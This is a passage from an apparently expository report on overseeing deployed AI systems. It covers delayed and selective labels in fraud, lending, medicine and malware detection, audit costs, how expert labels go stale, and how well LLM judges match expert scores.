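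Label delay is the time between a system's output and the label that shows whether it was right. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured it in a working card-fraud system, from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. About 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days.

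Much of this delay comes from the limited number of investigators, who have to confirm a fraud before they block the card. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the compromised cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud. The measurements leave out frauds that nobody noticed, so the true delays are longer.

Disputes can take much longer. A chargeback is a card payment that the customer's bank reverses. Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK* gives a standard limit of 120 days for chargebacks, and up to 540 in some circumstances. Antom's *Chargeback time frame (in calendar days)* lists 120 to 180 days to open a dispute, 5 to 20 for the merchant to respond, and 75 to 180 more for a result. If the customer opens the dispute on the last day and the merchant contests it, the result could therefore come 200 to 380 days after the payment.

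Most chargebacks arrive sooner. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, treated labels for one of Microsoft's online businesses as complete after 12 weeks. Microsoft's database marked each payment as legitimate until a chargeback arrived, so recent weeks appeared to have less fraud than they did.

Suppose 1% of payments are normally fraudulent and 40% of chargebacks arrive within four weeks. If fraud doubles to 2%, the newest month will show only 0.8% after four weeks, which looks better than the 1% recorded for older months. The overseer should compare months at the same age. A normal month would show 0.4% after four weeks, so 0.8% means fraud has doubled. This works as long as customers report fraud as quickly as before.

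Microsoft's researchers tried to predict current figures from complete data more than 12 weeks old and a partial chargeback rate from two weeks earlier. One of their targets was the share of payments that the bank authorised and that proved honest. In a ten-week field test, their best model for this target had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, against 9 for simple linear regression. They had to wait another 12 weeks for complete data before they could measure these errors.

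The delay can also depend on what the label turns out to be. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) reports that labels for fraud arrive quickly, while labels for most genuine payments arrive only after a fixed period. An overseer who counts only confirmed labels will therefore overestimate the fraud rate in recent data, and one who assumes that every unlabeled payment is genuine will underestimate it.

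Loan defaults take even longer to appear. Banks commonly declare a default when a payment is 90 days late, so if the first payment is due after one month, even a borrower who never pays will take about four months to default. Most people who default make some payments first. A lender that changes its AI system in January may have to wait until the following year to judge reasonably well how the new loans are performing.

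A biopsy can show within days or weeks whether a suspicious scan is cancer, but a missed cancer may go undetected for years. England invites women for breast screening every three years, so if an AI system misses a small tumour and the woman notices no symptoms, the next scan may be the first chance to find the error.

Labels for malicious software can arrive early and then change. Researchers often label a file by counting how many antivirus products detect it. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of labeled files, labels a file benign only if no product detects it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first submission. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) cites earlier work showing that malware labels settle after about a year. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, some verdicts changed from malicious to benign and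 others did the reverse.

Botacin and Gomes simulated what such delays do to a malware detector that retrains when its accuracy drops. They fed it Android apps in 250 batches of 500 and counted each undetected malicious app again in every batch until the detector caught it. Delaying the labels by 81 batches, about a third of the experiment, raised this measure of users' exposure by 50%. Limiting the number of apps that could be analysed raised it by up to 75%.

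A small shortage of capacity becomes a long delay because the backlog keeps growing. If 500 files arrive each day and a laboratory can analyse 450, it will have 5,000 waiting after 100 days, or about 11 days' work. In the simulation, being able to label only 90% of new apps did about as much harm as delaying every label by 11 batches, and being able to label only half did about as much as a delay of 51 batches. A batch need not correspond to a day, and real delays inside antivirus companies are not public. However, Botacin and Gomes cite earlier findings that a human analyst can handle about 80 queries a day and that half of antivirus products took around 19 days to respond to new threats.

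### Selective labels

Waiting for a label does not help if the system's own decision prevents the event that would supply it. A bank that blocks a payment seldom learns whether the payment was legitimate, because no money moves and the customer has nothing to dispute. A lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get labels.

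Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its AI system blocks 800 fraudulent payments and 700 legitimate ones, and approves the other 98,500, including 200 frauds. The system has made 900 mistakes, an error rate of 0.9%. But the bank learns only about the 200 frauds it approved, so it measures an error rate of 0.2%.

The measured error rate can fall when the system gets worse. Suppose the bank makes the system stricter, and it now blocks 950 frauds and 4,050 honest payments. Only 50 frauds get through, so the measured rate falls to 0.05%. But the true rate rises to 4.1%, because the blocked honest payments are also errors.

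When Stripe advises merchants on loosening their rules, its documentation says that they have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent. In a talk on Stripe's fraud models published by InfoQ, the speaker describes a business whose good customers complain about blocked payments. Stripe could raise the risk score above which it blocks payments from 50 to 70, but it has no outcomes for payments that scored between 50 and 70 because it blocked them.

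Other people's decisions affect the labels too. At Microsoft, Li and colleagues found that banks and human reviewers rejected more payments after reported fraud rose, and fewer after it fell. The chargeback rate could therefore change even if Microsoft's own system worked as before.

The bank can identify the frauds it missed but not its false alarms. A hospital that biopsies only the patients its AI flags has the opposite problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and the AI flags 500 patients, including 80 of those with cancer. The biopsies identify the 420 false alarms but none of the 20 missed cancers, so the AI appears to have found every cancer when it found only 80 of the 100.

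### What a random audit costs

The bank can correct its estimate by letting through a random tenth of the payments it would have blocked. That is 150 payments, of which about 80 will be fraudulent and 70 honest. Each one represents ten payments, so the bank can estimate that it wrongly blocks about 700, with a 95% range of roughly 580 to 820.

If the bank forgot to multiply by ten, it would count 80 frauds caught and 200 missed, and would wrongly conclude that its system catches only 29% of fraud. Multiplying the 80 by ten shows that the system caught 800 of 1,000 frauds, or 80%.

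If the average fraud costs $100, letting 80 through costs $8,000, or about $53 for each of the 150 labels. That is as expensive as many expert labels, though the bank also keeps 70 honest sales it would have lost. It could spend less by having an investigator contact the cardholders instead of letting the payments through. It could also let through fewer large payments than small ones, as long as every payment has some chance of selection and the bank weights each one to correct for that chance.

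*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a card-fraud system in which investigators checked the riskiest cases, up to 100 alerts a day. About 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so checking 100 random payments a day would have found about one fraud every five days. The paper concludes that fully random labelling is not feasible in any real fraud system. Adding a small random sample to the risk-based checks is more realistic.

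A random audit is harder in medicine because a hospital can't reasonably biopsy patients who look healthy to test its software. It can ask a radiologist to reread a random sample of the scans that the AI called normal, as Nash and colleagues suggest for chest X-rays, but it then has to pay for expert labels. In the invented hospital, 500 such scans would contain about one missed cancer on average, with a 35% chance of containing none. Reading them would take about 42 hours at five minutes a scan.

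Auditing more cases does not always increase total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a system that approves low-risk payments, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. The analysts also audit a random share of the automatic decisions. The system may automate a group of payments only if the audit results received so far show that the error rate for that group is below a set limit.

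| Share audited at random | Share of all payments that people review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

These figures are for a public dataset of online purchases, with simulated audits whose results arrive three days late. A 5% audit provides too little evidence to automate some safe payments, so analysts have to review them, while a 30% audit takes up much of the analysts' time. The best audit rate depends on the data and the delay. On a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, Deng found that a delay of seven periods cut the share of automated decisions from 75.3% to 42.4%, even with a 20% audit.

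On one day in the online purchase data, for example, the system had results from 6,643 audits of low-risk payments, which had found 85 errors. With a cautious allowance for chance, the error rate could be as high as 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system automatically approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, checking 24.4% of the day's payments in all. The actual error rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

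But the audit results were 15 days old on average, and the calculation assumed that the error rate had not changed since. If the rate could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the evidence would have been too weak to justify automating that group. Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without a limit on how fast the error rate can change, the same past labels are compatible with every current automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong. Allowing for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day cut average automation from 84.4% to 53.0%, and allowing for 0.1 points reduced it to zero.

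### Estimating the error rate before the labels arrive

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates the effect of late labels from that of missing ones. In a simulation where labels arrived about 25 cases late, estimates of recall (here, the share of frauds caught) were off by less than one percentage point on average. When the system's decisions hid most of the labels for flagged cases, estimated recall was 43 points too low, and adding the delay did not increase the error.

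They also tested the remedy on real card payments, hiding the labels of all but a random 10% of flagged payments. Over 15 runs, recall appeared 43 points too low without weights and half a point too low with them. But the weights need to be right. In another simulation, frauds were more likely to be audited than honest payments, and weights that ignored this made recall look 23 points too high.

Random audits also work poorly when errors are rare and the overseer wants a recent figure. Prati and de Faria gave payments less weight as they aged, so that the estimate would follow current performance. On the card data, this left the equivalent of fewer than two frauds in the calculation, and the estimates varied wildly from run to run.

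Another approach fills each gap with the model's own estimate of the probability of fraud, then replaces the estimate if the real label arrives. Using the raw estimates can greatly inflate the model's measured performance, because the payments it flags are the ones to which it assigns a high probability of fraud. On the card data, the model's true score on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was about 0.01 out of 1, but it appeared to be 0.95 when the raw estimates replaced the missing labels.

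Prati and de Faria therefore adjust the probabilities using the labels that have arrived so that, for example, about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of fraud are fraudulent. On the card data, this reduced the error in estimated recall to about one point when labels arrived immediately, but the estimate was still 14 points too low when they were delayed. The adjustment also depends on the random audit, because without it the model would have no labels from flagged payments.

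## How fast expert labels go stale

A label can be correct when an expert records it and misleading a year later. Its shelf life is how long it remains a valid guide to current cases. A stale label still describes the past. For example, if experts found errors in 5% of March's outputs, that remains true of March. But overseers also reuse old labels as a baseline for later error rates, as a test set for the next version of the system, and as training data for machine judges (AI models that score another system's outputs in place of an expert). Labels used in these ways must still be valid for current cases.

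### Why labels expire

Sometimes expert labels go stale because the cases change. When a hospital opens a children's ward, its X-ray system starts receiving images unlike the adult ones its radiologists labelled. The old labels are still correct, but they cover only adults and no longer represent the hospital's patients. An overseer who knows what has changed can often keep using the old labels by adding labels for some children's X-rays and weighting the two groups by their current shares.

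The correct answer can also change. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should prescribe a drug, a label that marked "no treatment needed" as correct may become wrong, even though the patient's record hasn't changed. Legal labels can become wrong in the same way when a court overrules a precedent or a legislature amends a statute. An AI system that follows the old rule will then score better against the old labels than one that follows the new rule.

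In fraud and security, adversaries change their behaviour in response to detectors. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found malware authors uploading early versions of their programs to public scanning services and rewriting them until no product detected them. New malware is therefore likely to be the kind that detectors miss, so an error rate measured on older malware will be too low for new malware.

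Finally, some labels go stale when the organisation replaces its AI system. A label on the case stays valid, because an X-ray that shows a fracture still shows it whichever model analyses the image. But a label on the old system's output, such as "This contract summary omits a liability cap", describes text that the new system will not produce. Experts can make such labels last longer by recording what a correct answer must contain. If a lawyer notes the cap and its clause number, a paralegal can check the next system's summary against the note.

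Researchers use "concept drift" to mean changes in the cases or in their correct answers, though usage varies. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) quotes a standard definition that covers only changes in the relation between a case and its correct answer. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) also includes changes in the mix of cases, which it calls "covariate drift", and calls changes in the correct answer "real concept drift". Covariate drift calls for labels on the new kinds of case, while real concept drift may force experts to relabel cases they have already labelled.

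### A simple model of decay

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a measurement, shows how shelf life affects the number of labels an overseer needs. Suppose labels have a half-life of h years, so that half of any batch is still valid after h years and a quarter after 2h. The share still valid after t years is 2^(−t/h), and labels expire at a rate of ln 2 / h a year, where ln 2 is about 0.693. To keep 1,000 valid labels, the overseer has to replace them at that rate:

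new labels a year ≈ 1,000 × ln 2 / h

| Half-life | New labels a year to keep 1,000 valid | Valid after one year if nobody replaces any |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 139 | 871 |
| 2 years | 347 | 707 |
| 1 year | 693 | 500 |
| 6 months | 1,386 | 250 |

If labels have a half-life of six months and the overseer replaces them as they expire, it buys more labels in a year than it holds at any one time, because many of the replacements also expire within the year. It could instead buy 750 labels once a year to get back to 1,000, but it would have only 250 valid labels just before each purchase.

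The model assumes the overseer can tell which labels have expired. If it cannot, stale labels stay in the set. With a half-life of five years, 34% of the labels in a three-year-old test set would be stale. If each of them now marked the correct answer as wrong, a perfect system would appear to get a third of cases wrong.

It also assumes that labels expire at a steady rate, which they often do not.

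### Medicine

Guidelines and the systematic reviews of trials they draw on give a rough idea of how long medical answers last. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, looking for new evidence important enough to warrant an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years, and reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date faster. For 23% of reviews the new evidence appeared within two years of publication, and for 7% it had appeared before publication. Part of this early ageing comes from slow publishing, since only 11% had new evidence within two years of the date when the reviewers stopped searching for trials. An expert who relies on a review published last month may be using considerably older evidence.

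The figures for guidelines are similar. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites a study in which about half of 17 US guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years. Its researchers recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. Official updates can take longer. *Updated recommendations* compared nine updated guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, with their originals and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. While an outdated guideline is still in force, a doctor who follows it and a doctor who follows the latest trials may label the same case differently.

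A single important change can make a guideline outdated while most of its advice still holds. Labels therefore probably have a longer half-life than the guidelines they are based on, and five years may be a low estimate for settled areas of medicine.

It is much too long for a new disease. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations that NICE staff reviewed continuously during the pandemic. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, and the median recommendation about drugs lasted only 335. If the model uses these figures as half-lives, every 1,000 labels need 343 new ones a year, or 756 if the labels are about drugs. These rates probably overstate how often the right answer changed, since some updates only corrected a link or clarified the wording.

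The recommendations did not expire steadily either. A quarter had expired by day 332, half by day 739 and three-quarters by day 781. About a quarter therefore expired within six weeks, which would have taken two years under steady decay with the same median. NICE withdrew many recommendations about how to run services, and each withdrawal counted as an expiry. An overseer whose labels depend on such guidance may need few new labels for two years and then several hundred at once.

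Language models can also repeat outdated answers. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight popular models on 512 medical questions for which the research conclusions had changed, and their answers matched the old conclusions better than the latest ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models asked for the guidance of a specific earlier year were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. These findings are compatible, because a model can repeat an outdated answer when no date is mentioned and still be unable to say what the guideline recommended in a particular year. If a machine judge and the system it scores both favor the old answer, the judge will pass the error, and it will take an expert who knows the current guidance to notice.

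Clinical prediction models already used in hospitals drift at very different speeds. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used sepsis prediction algorithm raised more alerts early in the Covid-19 pandemic, probably disrupting care. By contrast, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model that predicts deaths after surgery lost only a little accuracy in live use. That loss may have little to do with the model's age, because the original model covered both inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients.

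A hospital cannot tell from a good test result before release which of these patterns to expect. *Validation is not enough* points out that workflows, record-keeping and care pathways keep changing after staff come to depend on a system.

### Law

Legal answers can change overnight. On 28 June 2024 the US Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a lawyer had approved an AI-written memo that told a client to expect such deference, that label would have been right on 27 June and wrong the next day. The court did not reopen earlier cases that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, so a label about one of those actions could still be valid.

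Other legal answers expire on a known date. The US federal estate tax exempts $13.99 million for someone who died in 2025 and $15 million for someone who dies in 2026. The first figure still applies to people who died in 2025, so a label marking it correct lasts indefinitely if it includes the year of death, but otherwise becomes wrong within months. Labels on contract questions may likewise need the signing date, since a new statute may apply only to agreements signed after it takes effect.

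Labels about what a document says stay accurate much longer than labels about what the law is. A later judgment cannot change whether a contract contains a liability cap, but it may change whether a court would enforce the cap. Developers can therefore use the same test set for years if their tool extracts clauses, but not if it gives legal advice.

Recording the statute or case on which each label depends is more useful than estimating a half-life for labels from the rate at which courts overrule precedents, because one decision may affect none of an overseer's labels or hundreds. Lawyers already use citators, databases that flag a case when a later court overrules or doubts it, and a similar search could find the labels that need rechecking. If 60 of 1,000 labels rest on an amended statute and a lawyer needs ten minutes to recheck each, the job takes ten hours. Without that record, the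 lawyer might have to recheck all 1,000, which would take about 167 hours.

Language models probably have the same trouble with superseded law as with superseded medicine. Forty years of judgments and textbooks applied *Chevron*, and far less text explains that it was overruled.

### Security

Security has the most detailed measurements because malware collections record when each program first appeared, which lets researchers train a detector on old samples and test it on later ones. The *LAMDA* collection holds about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. One standard detector, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, scored 97.5 out of 100 on F1 when tested on other apps from those years. It averaged 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

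Missed malware accounts for the decline. The detector missed 1.7% of malicious apps at first, 51% in 2016 and 2017, and 64% after that. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of harmless apps throughout, so a company that relied on complaints about false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

Very few of the labels had become wrong. Of the 369,906 apps labeled malicious in the collection, antivirus products now classify 2,985, or 0.8%, as harmless. The share was higher for some years, reaching 5.2% for apps from 2017. The detector failed mainly because malware and ordinary apps had changed, so correct labels on old apps were a poor guide to new ones.

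Other collections show slower decay. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a Windows malware detector lost 4.3 points over about a year and a half. *Moirae* (2026) reports a much larger loss over four years for an Android detector. Saul and colleagues tested a Windows detector trained on one month of labelled files.

| Detector's training data | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2013–14 (*LAMDA*) | F1 of 97.5 on the same years | 59.5 on 2016–17; 47.2 on 2018–25 |
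| Android apps, 2011–16 (*Moirae*) | 92.5% accuracy on 2017 | 61.5% on 2021 |
| Windows programs, up to September 2019 (Saul and colleagues) | F1 of 97.5 | 91 after a year |
| Windows programs, before mid-2023 (*AsmRAG*) | F1 of 94.8 on mid-2023 | 90.5 on late 2024 |

Labels go stale unevenly in security, as they do in medicine. The *LAMDA* detector's scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. The detector in Saul and colleagues' test performed well for about eight months and then got worse. Until June 2020 it missed fewer than 5% of programs from malware families it had seen in training, but by September it missed 15%. Anyone who tested it for only the first six months would have concluded that its training labels were lasting well.

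How long labels last also depends on what a system learns from them. That detector learned from features of the file, such as its size and byte patterns, which malware authors can easily change. Saul and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write detection rules from the same month of malware, based on what each program did when it ran, such as how it hid its files. With Gemini deciding the unclear cases, these rules missed 3% to 7% of malware from known families in every month of the year.

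Gemini may have seen some of this malware during training, since the files date from 2019 and 2020. To check, the team wrote new rules from malware that first appeared in 2026, after Gemini's training data ended. These rules caught 93.9% of other samples from that year, almost the same as before, which suggests that Gemini's memory of the malware does not explain the result. The test does not show that the new rules will last, because the malware used to write and test them appeared in the same year.

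Regular retraining helps, but sometimes not for long. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that some malware generates by formula to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2023 data got rapidly worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought only brief improvements. Haque and colleagues report that an earlier method for detecting Android malware, in which experts label new apps along the way, scored 92.4 on a seven-year collection but only 43 on *LAMDA*.

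### Finance

Some loan labels go stale before the lender receives them. If it takes 18 months to learn whether a borrower will repay, and such labels have a half-life of three years, 29% of them have expired by the time they arrive. The meaning of a recorded outcome can also change. In 2020 the CARES Act, the US pandemic relief law, required lenders that let borrowers postpone payments to keep reporting those accounts as current if they had been current before. A credit model trained on such records would treat some borrowers who could not pay as good risks.

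Fraud labels usually arrive sooner, but they also go stale. Deng proposes that a bank automate a decision only while the error rate estimated from random audits stays within a set limit. Before comparing that rate with the limit, the bank would add an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since the audited payments were made.

The allowance is the largest daily rise the bank considers possible, multiplied by the average age of the audits. If labels arrive d days late and the bank pools W days of them, the average age is d + (W − 1)/2. For example, a delay of three days and a pool of 25 days give an average age of 15 days. Pooling more days would give the bank more audits, but would also raise their average age and therefore the allowance.

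In the best case, the audits find no errors at all. For a single test at 95% confidence, a 2% limit and an allowance of a, the number of audits needed is then

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (0.02 − a))

| Largest daily rise assumed | Allowance for audits 15 days old | Error-free audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 149 |
| 0.02 points | 0.3 points | 175 |
| 0.10 points | 1.5 points | 598 |
| 0.14 points | 2.1 points | No number is enough |

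In the last row the allowance alone exceeds the limit, so even a million clean audits would not justify automation.

Deng's full method requires more audits than this, because it tests up to 40 cut-off scores for each of two decisions in every period, and each test is another chance to be wrong. If the bank accepts a 5% risk of ever automating an unsafe group, it needs 390 error-free audits in the first period and 846 by the hundredth, even with no allowance for labels ageing. Real audits also find errors, which is why the earlier online-purchase example needed thousands.

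The resulting workload varied widely across three public datasets. These figures assume that the error rate does not rise between the audit and the decision.

| Data | Error limit for approvals | Share audited | Decisions automated | Payments people review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Cryptocurrency transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

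These workloads include the audits, but they are averages, and the workload is higher in busy periods. On the European card data, a team large enough to review half of all payments would have had too much work in 41% of the simulated hours.

The bank's decision to automate depends on the daily rise in the error rate that it assumes, and past audits may not help it choose a figure. In Deng's data, audits were so sparse that they could not rule out rises many times larger than the error limit. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, a bank that made no allowance for ageing wrongly automated in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% for a bank that made the right allowance. But a bank that allowed for 50% more than it needed almost never automated, even when automation was safe.

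Deng also tested a policy that set its cut-off scores once, on earlier audits, and never updated them. It did about as well on the online purchases and the cryptocurrency data. On the European cards it automated more payments (88.6%), and fraud among them stayed well within the limit. The earlier audits were therefore still reliable in these data, but the test periods were short (112 days for the online purchases and one day for the European cards). The argument for fresh audits is that a bank cannot know in advance when the error rate will rise.

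### Machine judges

A machine judge trained on expert labels can go stale when the systems it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They collected answers to competition-style maths problems from nine language models. Four older or smaller models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five newer or larger ones solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They combined three base models with three training methods to produce nine kinds of judge.

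All nine judges trained only on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker ones', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers instead were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the old judges. This gain is better evidence than the drop that the old judges were out of date, because it compares two judges on the same test. The drop could occur because stronger models make subtler mistakes, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since eight of the nine retrained judges were more accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker ones'.

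Retraining did little harm to the judges' performance on older answers. The retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better on the weaker models' answers than judges trained on those models. An overseer replacing a system gradually could therefore use one new judge for both versions, and may not have to train it from scratch. Singh and colleagues gave three of the old judges further training on the newer answers. Two came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers, and the third was still 3.3 points behind.

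New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. A judge used in a hospital or law firm handles new cases every day, so its accuracy on its training cases will usually overstate its accuracy in practice.

We can't estimate how fast expert labels go stale from these results, because all nine models that wrote the answers came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and the two groups differed in size and ability as well as age. A second set of questions, covering 14 subjects including law, showed similar patterns, but every question had a known answer, so the team could label new responses automatically. A hospital that replaces its note-writing system has no answer key, so its doctors have to label some of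 the new system's notes before the hospital can retrain its judge or even find out whether it needs retraining.

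## How well machine judges reproduce expert judgements

A machine judge can score thousands of outputs for the price of a few expert labels. This helps an overseer only if the scores are close to those qualified experts would give.

The judge is usually a general-purpose language model. Its prompt contains instructions, the case (such as a contract or a consultation transcript), the output to score and a rubric. The model replies with a score and often a short reason. Suppose an AI has summarised a supply contract, and a lawyer's rubric gives 5 points for stating the liability cap, 3 for the notice terms and 2 for the governing law. If the judge finds the cap and half of the notice terms in the summary, but not the governing law, the summary scores (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10, or 65%.

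Some prompts also include a reference answer written by an expert, which makes the judge's task easier. If the reference gives the cap as £2 million in clause 14, the judge only has to look for that figure in the summary. Without the reference, the judge has to find the cap in the contract, and may miss it for the same reason as the system that wrote the summary.

Other judges compare two outputs and pick the better one. Researchers often show each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever answer comes first. They may also combine several models in a jury, which decides by majority vote or average score.

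### Checking a judge against experts

To check a machine judge, experts score a sample of outputs with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. The overseer also needs to know how often two experts agree with each other. A judge that agrees with a doctor on 80% of outputs is poor if two doctors agree on 95%, but about as good as a second doctor if they agree on 80%.

A panel of machine judges can agree with doctors more often than doctors agree with each other, even if no single judge is more accurate than a doctor. Suppose doctors and judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two doctors will agree on 82% of cases. A majority vote of three judges will be right 97% of the time and will agree with any one doctor on 88% of cases.

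In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, a jury of three models agreed with three clinicians more closely, on average, than the clinicians agreed with each other. The average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.73 between the jury and a clinician, and 0.64 between clinicians. A majority vote averages out individual errors, so the test's developers do not conclude that the jury is more expert. They also chose this jury as the best of 455 juries on the same clinicians' labels, so it may do somewhat worse on new labels.

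Some measures of agreement are lenient because they count near matches. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, the machine jury's scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, with the lowest figure for clinical safety. Two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

The human baseline can also come from only a few cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of models matched expert panels more closely than a second set of human panels did. But the second panels rescored only 30 cases, while the jury was compared with the expert panels on 300 diagnoses.

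### Rubrics written by clinicians and by a model

Shah and colleagues tested whether a model can write the rubric, not just apply it. Their 823 cases were parts of patient encounters, 736 of them real and 87 invented. For each case, two clinicians working separately each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A clinician's rubric passed only if a machine judge using it scored that clinician's best note above the worst in all three runs. OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each case, but its rubrics did not have to pass this test.

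The 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months. The cost analysis counts 3,108 accepted rubrics, slightly more than the 3,060 given elsewhere in the paper. On that count, each rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The cost rises to about $56 each if only the 1,646 clinician rubrics that were used are counted. The 823 rubrics from o3 cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

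Shah and colleagues then had seven versions of a note-writing system produce ten notes per case. The same machine judge scored the notes with each rubric, and the team compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Versions of the system | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
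| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Agreement was still modest. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics rank 71% of pairs of notes in the same order.

About two-thirds of the change between the rows occurred because clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other once most notes were good (median scores had risen from about 84% to 95%). Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so it seems more likely that the newer notes were easier to rank by its criteria.

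These rankings compare notes within a case, so they do not show whether o3's rubrics alone would have picked the same version of the system as the best. The prompt for o3 covered only how faithfully a note recorded the encounter, while clinicians' rubrics could also reward safety and appropriate treatment. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system, funded the study and employs or contracts four of its authors.

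The clinicians' time cost only about $1.60 per note across the study's 57,610 notes because the team reused each clinician-written rubric for 70 notes. A hospital that monitors live notes sees each encounter only once, so a clinician would have to write a new rubric for every note, at $29.50 or more. To save money, the hospital would need model-written rubrics or one general rubric for all its notes.

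### Training a judge on a few cases

General-purpose models often apply a rubric differently from doctors. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models the rubrics from earlier studies and compared their scores with those of the doctors who had graded the same answers. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the doctors 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 28%. A model's strictness also varied by task. Claude was the harshest of the three on difficult published cases and the most lenient on emergency ones.

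The team therefore trained a judge called PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, with one set per rubric. The training answers for each task came from 2 to 46 cases. Because doctors had given most answers high marks, the team repeated the rarer low-scoring and middling examples in the training data. In a test without this step, the judge's scores shifted towards the most common ones.

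The table shows how often scores agreed, meaning that they differed by no more than one point on a five-point scale or 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

| Task | Two doctors | Best of the three leading models | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 92% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 76% | 81% |
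| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% | 46% | 61% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% | 72% | 80% |

PrecepTron matched the doctors on the first three tasks, although training lowered its kappa on the emergency cases from 0.68 to 0.60. It fell short of them on diagnostic reasoning and treatment decisions, but the evidence is weakest for these tasks because each had two training cases and only three or four test cases.

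Even two training cases can require many labels. For diagnostic reasoning, the two cases supplied 93 scored answers, which would cost about $1,400 to score at five minutes each and $180 an hour. Checking the judge required another 185 scored answers. A hospital that copied the method would also need a test set, because good results on one task do not carry over to another.

Cheaper adjustments worked less well. Adding five scored examples to Qwen's prompt improved its results on some tasks but cut its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron runs on one large graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

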